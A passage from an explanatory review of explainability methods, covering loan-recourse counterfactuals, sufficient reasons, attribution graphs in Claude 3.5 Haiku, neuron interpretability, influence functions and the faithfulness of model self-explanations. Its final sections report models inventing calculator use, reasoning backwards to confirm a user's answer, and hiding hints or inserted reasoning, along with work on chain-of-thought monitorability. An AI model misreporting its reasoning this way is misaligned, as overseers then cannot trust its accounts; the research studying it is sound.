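*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that this choice gives lenders a new kind of power. A lender could use it to help the applicant, or to describe the changes that would get her a loan at the interest rate most profitable to the lender. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals so that the applicant can choose for herself. But a lender that offers enough of them reveals its model. In the loan example, an applicant who knows all three pairs, and knows that nothing shorter works, has learned seven of the lender's eight decisions and can easily guess the last.

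### Changes a person can make

The nearest counterfactual may require something impossible, such as being younger. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, limit recourse to changes in actionable features, the ones a person can do something about. Age is immutable in their terms. A doctorate is conditionally immutable, because people can gain one but not lose it. Their method replaces distance with cost and considers only feasible changes:

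minimize cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is the change and A(x) is the set of changes available to someone with input x. For linear models, a standard solver found the easiest change, or proved that none existed, in under a tenth of a second. Many other methods can't prove that no change exists, because their search may have missed one.

Suppose the missed payment will stay on the applicant's file for years. She can then use only one of the three pairs, raising her income and reducing her debt, which brings her score to 65. If the lender raised its cutoff from 60 to 70, she would have no recourse, although the model would be the same. Ustun and colleagues include the cutoff among the ordinary development choices that can remove recourse. They also point out that a simple, fully visible model can leave people without recourse.

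Leaving out features people can't change makes the advice more practical but less informative about the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that doing so could hide that a refusal depended largely on something like race, and persuade people that it was due to factors under their control.

They identify four assumptions behind advice of this kind: a change in a feature corresponds to an action in the real world; the training data alone can show how changes in different features compare; the rest of the person's life is irrelevant; and the model is stable, has only two possible outcomes and never penalizes a change in the recommended direction.

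These assumptions may not hold. Someone who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, which may count against her. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. Staying in a job to build up years of employment could mean turning down one with better health insurance. A model might even score people with two to four years in their job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would hurt her chances. And advice that would get a borrower an expensive loan is of little use if she wants a low interest rate.

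### Actions with side effects

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, address the problem that one action can change several features. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the applicant's balance. Her total would then be $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is enough for approval.

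The calculation uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on its causes. Here the equation is balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U covers everything else that affects the person's balance. The applicant's figures give U = $2,500. The program keeps that value, sets the salary to $85,000 and recalculates the balance. It then searches for the set of actions that takes the least effort and leads to approval once their side effects are included.

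Karimi and colleagues prove that an action copied from a counterfactual reliably produces the intended input only if the features it changes don't affect other features. Such side effects can help, as they do here, or cancel the action's benefit. But the causal method requires equations describing these effects, and lenders rarely know them.

### Changing the score or changing the outcome

Advice can also change a model's output without changing the condition the model is meant to predict. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor flagged because of a cough could get in by taking cough drops, but would be just as infectious. Both counterfactuals and Karimi's causal recourse can recommend this, because they aim only to change the model's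 output. Borrowers do much the same when they ask for a higher credit limit to improve their debt ratio.

König and colleagues would recommend only actions that are likely to change the true outcome, such as getting vaccinated. If the model is accurate, its prediction should then reflect the improvement. This explains less about the decision, because the applicant learns how to become a better borrower, which may have little to do with why she scored 40. It also rules out some easy routes to approval. They concede that gaming a model may be justified when the model performs a morally questionable task.

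The distinction becomes more important when the lender retrains its model. Ordinary retraining can overturn earlier advice, sometimes even when the data haven't changed. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) also studied how people who follow advice alter the data for the next model. In their example, a company that screens software engineers has found that good programmers often publish code on the website GitHub. If it advises rejected applicants to post more, many will use tools that post automatically. Posting will then no longer indicate skill, and a model trained on the new data will reject them again. A master's degree should remain a better sign of skill, because earning one teaches people something.

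They tested this in simulations, including one based on real college admissions data in which a model predicted first-year grades. Applicants followed the advice they were given, and the researchers retrained the model on a mixture of old and new applications. The acceptance rate then fell by nearly 80% for standard counterfactuals and for causal recourse, but didn't fall for improvement-focused advice. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by assuming that changing a symptom of ability always took less effort than changing a cause. Improvement-focused advice can still fail. In one of their constructed examples, weaker applicants earn a degree as advised, but so many do that the retrained model rejects everyone with their profile.

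According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter's group wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honor even if the model has changed. That would protect people who spend years following the advice. But if the advice doesn't improve the true outcome, the promise commits the lender to decisions it knows are wrong, according to the 2022 paper on improvement-focused recourse. Such promises seem reasonable mainly for advice that makes the applicant more likely to repay.

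### What was enough for the refusal

The applicant could also ask which parts of her application were enough to cause the refusal, regardless of the rest. In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had earlier developed LIME, introduced a method for finding these parts called Anchors. An anchor is a set of feature values that nearly always produces the same output. The program fixes those values, samples values for the other features, and measures how often the output stays the same. It accepts the set as an anchor if this share, called the precision, is above a chosen level, such as 95%.

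If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, low income has a precision of 75%, since the lender refuses three of the four kinds of applicant who have it. Low income and high debt together have a precision of 100%. But precision depends on the sample. If only 4% of low-income applicants had no other problem, low income alone would pass with a precision of 96%. The lender could then say that low income was enough for a refusal, even though the model approves people whose only problem is low income.

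Marques-Silva, Darwiche and others developed logic-based methods that allow no exceptions. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the output on input v if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

and no feature can leave S without breaking the guarantee. Here f(x) is the final label, such as approve or refuse. These are the minimal sets that the logic-based critics of SHAP use to define relevance. For the refused applicant, any two of her three problems form one.

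Her sufficient reasons are the same three pairs as her shortest counterfactuals, but the two don't always match. The applicant with low income, high debt and no missed payment scores 50, and her only sufficient reason is low income and high debt together. She has two counterfactuals of one change each, because fixing either problem gets her the loan. Changing an output requires changing at least one feature in every sufficient reason for it. The smallest sets of changes that do this are exactly the minimal counterfactual sets, and the same relationship holds in reverse. Programs use this to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

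Ignatiev and colleagues combine the two in a new kind of counterfactual, which lists what has to change, what has to stay the same and what is free to vary. If the applicant who scores 50 raises her income, her score rises to 72. But if she also misses a payment, she scores 57 and the lender refuses her again. An ordinary counterfactual would include only the change in income, while the new kind would also include the need to keep her payment record clean. This addresses a complaint by Barocas and colleagues that people may undo their own progress by changing something nobody warned them about.

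### What a guarantee costs

The standard algorithm for finding a sufficient reason starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. At each step, a solver looks for an input that matches the case on all the features still fixed but gets a different output. If the solver finds one, the algorithm fixes that feature again.

For the original applicant, freeing her income doesn't change the result, since she still has high debt and a missed payment. Freeing her debt as well would allow an application with only a missed payment, which scores 65, so debt has to stay fixed. The missed payment has to stay fixed for a similar reason, so the program returns high debt and the missed payment. If it had started with debt, it would have returned low income and the missed payment. As with counterfactuals, the reason she gets can depend on a technical choice she never sees.

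The algorithm needs only one check per feature, but a single check can be very slow for a random forest or a neural network. Finding an optimal explanation can be even harder. *Why this and not that?* (2025) proved that most versions of the problem for questions of the form "why P but not Q?" belong to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP, even for simple logical formulas.

Computing these explanations is now feasible for models of tabular data. On tree-based models with 50 trees per class, Ignatiev and colleagues found a sufficient reason in a median of 0.27 seconds, and all 3,755 searches finished. The length of the reasons may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The median reason contained 8 features for the tree-based models and 15 for neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters. The team's new counterfactuals were also quick to compute and typically changed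 a single feature. For the neural networks, however, the median counterfactual required 17 other features to stay the same, which leaves a person following it very little room for other changes in her life.

Larger networks require shortcuts. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses simplified versions of the network and refines them as needed. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels of an image at once. This is risky if a program only tests pixels individually, because the label may stay the same when either of two pixels is freed but change when both are. Similarly, the refused applicant would still be refused if any one of their problems were removed, but not if two were. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how far a group of pixels could push the output toward another label, and frees the group only if that limit is too low to change the label.

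On a network that recognizes traffic signs, the best earlier method took 185 seconds per image and kept an average of 338 pixels. FAME took 7.4 seconds and kept 322. It was also faster on a second traffic-sign network, but kept slightly more pixels there, 333 compared with 313. FAME can keep pixels that aren't needed because its limits are cautious. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied it to a deeper network, a ResNet, and believe these are the first formal explanations for a network that complex.

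The guarantee for images is much weaker than the one for the loan table because it covers only small changes to the free pixels. For the traffic signs, the limit is 0.01 on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Within that limit, holding the 322 pixels fixed is enough to keep the label the same. The guarantee would not apply if someone painted over the rest of the sign.

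## Can an output be traced to steps inside the network or to its training data?

Attributions, counterfactuals and sufficient reasons all describe an output in terms of input features. This works for a loan form because a missed payment means something by itself. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a single pixel doesn't, and many words on a page mean little by themselves. A 500-word page also contains about 125,000 pairs of words that could interact, compared with three pairs of features on the loan form.

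Even a correct attribution can leave out how the model reached its output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution would presumably give most of the credit to "Dallas", "state" and "capital". It could do so whether the model first arrived at Texas and then at its capital, or had memorized a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the steps inside the network to find out which, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

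### Neurons and internal features

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which many layers update in turn. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The other layers, called MLPs, use neurons to process each token separately. Each neuron computes a single number (its activation) from the stream, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the stream.

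Early studies found that many neurons responded to unrelated things, which makes single neurons harder to use as units of explanation. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons.

Researchers therefore trained second networks to represent the neurons' activity using many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million such units from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model. Researchers call these units features, but this section uses "internal features" to distinguish them from features of the input.

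### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues used a method described in full by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. It starts by replacing the MLPs with a more readable substitute, a cross-layer transcoder:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec aᵏ, summed over layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, and aˡ lists the activations of the internal features there. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The substitute adds the contributions of the active features at this and all earlier layers to get ŷˡ, its estimate of the original MLP's output. The two W's are tables of weights, with a separate table for each layer or pair of layers. Training adjusts these weights to make the estimates accurate while penalizing the use of many features at once.

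For Haiku, the largest substitute had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized error was still 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer test model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

The second step adapts the substitute to a single prompt. The researchers correct its errors by adding "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. The adapted version reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

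Next come the causal links. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight connecting the two. With attention fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input, as in a linear model, so there is no need to average gradients along a path as Integrated Gradients does.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the fourth step is pruning. The program scales the arrows into each node so that their absolute sizes sum to 1. If A now stands for the table of these scaled arrows, the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

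B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning the graph keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior the graph had accounted for. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand and label each group.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the activity of a group of features in that model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

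### From Dallas to Austin

The graph for the Dallas prompt contains the two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that connects Dallas directly to Austin.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity, which is a stronger change than switching them off. The tests may therefore exaggerate how much the features did on the original prompt.

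In the most convincing test, the researchers took the features for California from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt and suppressed those for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if it had only memorized a sentence about Dallas. Similar swaps worked for some places that aren't US states, though these sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

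The results for arithmetic were less clear. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of features in Haiku that tracked the approximate size of the sum and another that tracked its last digit. The model may describe a different method when asked. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing the features for the number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

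### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of the model's output for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model did.

The most serious omission was that the graphs showed what information attention had moved, but not why. Asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active after "(B)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs.

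Unusual text can make an output hard to trace. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled capitals and misspellings, but researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its origin because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can cause an output. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active unless something suppresses them, so explaining a made-up answer requires explaining why those features were inactive.

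Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence the graphs predicted between pairs of features with the actual effects of interventions, and found a correlation of 0.72. The adapted substitute matched the original fairly well one layer after an intervention, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so short links in a graph deserve more confidence than long chains.

Newer tools are often designed to show less than a full graph. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out which concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer, using the average effect of changes at that layer on later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activations into clusters, fitting each separately and giving little weight to clusters with noisy results. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.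 Such a lens might reveal "Texas" at an intermediate layer as the model processes the Dallas prompt, but it would not show what caused "Texas" to appear there.

The two best-known interpretability teams have also moved away from describing whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that the team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, toward monitoring models and finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviors. Finding those causes is local explanation, but it is meant for developers investigating an incident rather than for the people a decision affects.

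### Are neurons readable after all?

In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are readable, which would mean that attribution graphs don't need a substitute for them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits directly through neurons, including for the task of naming the capital of the state a city is in, and found that neurons could give descriptions as sparse as those from trained internal features. This conflicts with tests by Ameisen and colleagues, in which trained features clearly did better than neurons at balancing readability against accuracy.

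In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its original evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

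Cammarata's explanation is that neurons come to detect new things related to what they already detect. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone looking only at the first and last would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. But defining "related" this broadly means that fewer neurons count as mixed, and Cammarata says that the percentages depend on what one counts as related.

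*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer measurements from a different Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, so a description that got only the general topic right might pass.

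A sparse set of neurons can also be a large one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep error from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron had one clear job, a complete account of a single token in the largest model would have about 286,000 entries, and somebody would have to prune it as Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs.

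*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) interprets a neuron by what it contributes to the output, whereas earlier work mostly looked at what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in an open Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

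This is the more useful measure for explaining a single output. A neuron may do one thing in a prompt about software and another in a prompt about the Bible. That complicates a description of the whole network, but it needn't confuse an explanation of either answer. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, most of them for concepts related to the fact. So single neurons may be interpretable even when no single neuron is the reason for an answer.

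The older theory may still be right about the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress concepts there, where the need for space is greater, but not in the neurons, because compression everywhere would create too much interference.

### Which training examples were responsible?

None of these methods shows where in the training data a model learned the information it uses. Training-data attribution estimates how an output would have changed if one training example had been left out. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example, but repeating this for every example in a large dataset would take far too much computation.

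Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The estimated change in output f from removing example z is

(1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, n is the number of training examples and L is the model's error on z. ∇L measures how strongly z was pulling on the parameters when training ended. H contains the second derivatives of the average error, which measure how strongly the rest of the data resist changes to the parameters. Dividing the pull by this resistance gives the shift in the parameters, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in output.

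Suppose the refused applicant's score of 40 is the average over ten past borrowers who had the same three problems. Four repaid and count as 100 each, and six defaulted and count as 0. With half the squared difference as the error, a defaulter's pull is 40 − 0 = 40 and H is 1, so the estimated effect of removing one defaulter is 40/10 = 4 points. The true effect is 4.4 points, because the average of the remaining nine is 400/9, or 44.4.

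The estimate becomes less accurate when a group of cases is removed. Under the formula, removing four defaulters would add 16 points, giving a score of 56 and another refusal. The average would actually be 400/6, or 66.7, and the lender would approve the loan. The past cases can still matter a great deal to her. If two of the six defaults were clerical errors, correcting them would bring the score to exactly 60.

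For a neural network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so programs never write it out. They approximate the division by H step by step, treat the layers as independent, or compress the gradients first, and each shortcut adds error.

The larger difficulty is that the formula assumes training ended at a well-defined best point. Training a deep network usually stops short of one, and many parameter settings would do almost equally well. In some directions the error is nearly flat, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Halving that number from 0.002 to 0.001 doubles the estimated influence. Developers add a small constant to H to prevent this, but then the estimate depends on the constant. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper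 ones. Retraining without an example doesn't reliably isolate its effect either, because a different random start can change an output more than removing the example does.

Researchers now usually validate these methods by removing many random subsets of the training data, retraining each time, and measuring how well the predicted outputs correlate with the real ones. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom reported that existing methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the real outputs on large networks. Their method came close to the best possible result by taking derivatives through the entire training run instead of relying on H at the end. This avoids the assumption about a best point, but it requires working back through the whole run for each output someone wants to explain.

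Showing the person similar past cases takes less computation. A program can search the training data for the examples that produce internal activity most like that of the present case, but those examples may have had little influence on the output. Prototype networks avoid this problem by comparing each input with a small set of learned typical examples and computing the output from the similarities. Either way, someone has to choose which cases to show. All ten past borrowers match the refused applicant exactly, so a lender that showed her only one who defaulted would leave out the four who repaid.

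## Can a language model explain its own answer?

Anyone using a language model can ask it to explain its answer, whereas tracing the answer through the network takes specialists and access to the model's parameters. If a lender used a language model to assess applications, its staff could ask why the model had refused one and get a fluent reply in seconds. But the model generates its explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the steps that led to the answer.

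### Explaining afterwards and reasoning beforehand

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. While writing the explanation, the model can draw on the question, the answer and its internal activity from earlier tokens, but it can also produce the reasons people usually give for such an answer.

A model can instead write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. This often improves results on hard problems. The answer can depend on the written steps, because the model processes them as it continues, but it doesn't have to. The model may have arrived at an answer before writing the first step, or the steps may omit something in the prompt that affected the result.

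Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal steps. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. On a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph suggested that the model had guessed, but the graphs are too incomplete to rule out a hidden calculation.

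In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model internally divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though the real value is about 0.76. Its written reasoning appeared to start with the cosine and confirm the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

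### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku's account of how it adds 36 and 59 is a well-known example of a model's explanation not matching its internal steps. The model correctly answers 95. When asked how it got that, it replies that it added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

In the attribution graph, features for the sum's approximate size and features for its last digit work in parallel, with no carrying. Features for adding something near 57 lead to features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and these lead to features for a sum near 92. Meanwhile, features for a number ending in 9 combine with those for a number ending in 6, and the model has memorized that such a pair gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

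The researchers also traced the 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method there. Its explanation was partly right, since it did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it made up the carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters toward correct answers, without requiring that method. Other models also add in unusual ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, so called because it adds numbers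 as rotations. On a dial with ten positions, for example, moving 6 places from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Attribution graphs work for only some prompts, so most tests of self-explanations deliberately introduce something that influences the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues added text to prompts that suggested a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the added text shifted the models' answers significantly, but their reasoning did not mention it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models generally gave other reasons for the answers the added text had produced.

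In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. When the models used a hint, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than half the time. Reasoning models have sometimes written that they saw no hints in the question while using one.

People, too, can misstate the reasons for their choices. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably weren't the causes. But an institution can't treat a model's explanation as reliable just because human explanations share the problem.

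*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested the effect of inserting text into a model's reasoning that told it to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some insertions gave a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others gave an outrageous one, such as hatred of humans. The insertions affected the answers, but the models tended not to disclose this. So a chain of thought can be a cause of an answer even when the model's later explanation of that answer leaves it out.

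Researchers disagree about how much it proves when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful, because every explanation leaves things out and steps that omit one influence may still describe others correctly. This is a fair point about a sum or a diagnosis, but it is less reassuring when the omitted influence decided the outcome, as it did when Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer.

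Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought covers only the reasoning the model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

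### Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

Hint tests are informative only when a model falls for the hint, which happens less often as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. An explanation that conveys how the model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and the test measures whether it does.

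The observer, itself a language model, sees a question, the answer of the model under study, and a second question that differs slightly. It predicts the answer to the second question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative value means it made the predictions worse.

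Suppose a language model decided loans exactly as in the lender's table. Six other kinds of applicant differ from the refused applicant in one or two features, and the model would refuse three of them and approve three. An observer who knows only that the model refused her would predict six refusals and get three right. If the model's explanation is that it refuses anyone with at least two problems, the observer gets all six right and the NSG is 1. If its explanation is that it refuses anyone with low income, the observer gets four right and the NSG is (4/6 − 3/6) / (3/6), or 0.33.

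Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. For each dataset, they sampled 1,000 pairs of cases. The second case in a pair was normally a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, which avoided the implausible cases that artificial edits can produce. Five language models served as observers, and four of them were also among the 18 tested.

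Every model's explanations helped the observers on average. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a small Gemma model. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger Qwen models gave better explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. More reasoning before the answer added little.

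The NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse, and one of these models had an NSG of −30.4%.

Part of the gain also arises because observers without explanations too often expected the answer to change when it didn't. One observer made this error in 35.4% of such cases without explanations and 18.2% with them. The two strongest observers were less prone to it, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. But Mayne and colleagues found that their conclusion held with a different baseline, so this bias doesn't account for the whole effect.

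### Could another model have explained it as well?

An explanation might help an observer simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's | Difference in points |
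| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, self-explanations did better than another model's explanations, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Some of the advantage could come from a model rereading its chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write one, had an advantage too.

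However, the advantage is small. About nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model with no access to the first model's internal activity. Observers could therefore have learned most of the same information from any capable model defending the same answer.

### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models. Some of these errors may have causes other than the explanation, because a model that answers the same question differently at different times is hard to predict even from an accurate explanation.

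In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, killing the four men again. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

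The wider results don't support the idea that models hide social biases in particular. When models predicted someone's income, their explanations were most often misleading if the two cases differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect on how often explanations were misleading. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

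### Prediction and cause

An explanation can score well on this test without reporting what caused the answer. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 misdescribes its method, but an observer who relied on it would still correctly predict the answer 94 for 36 + 58, and the answer to every other sum the model gets right.

The loan example shows that a false explanation can still score well. The explanation that the model refuses anyone with low income is false, because the model approves low-income applicants who have no other problem and refuses some applicants whose income isn't low. Yet the explanation's NSG of 0.33 is close to the best average in the study.

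Using real records makes the problem worse in one respect. Suppose again that a postcode group exactly matches low income in the lender's files, but this time the model uses the postcode. If it attributed its refusals to low income, observers would predict its answers to real applications just as well as if it had mentioned the postcode. Only an artificial case that separates postcode from income could reveal which one the model uses, and this may matter a great deal if the lender isn't allowed to use postcodes.

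The prediction test and the hint test can also give different results. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to keep their reasoning short. On seven tasks, their reasoning mostly became less useful for predicting answers to related questions. But the models acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before, so the hint test alone would have missed most of the loss.

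### Can models observe their own internal states?

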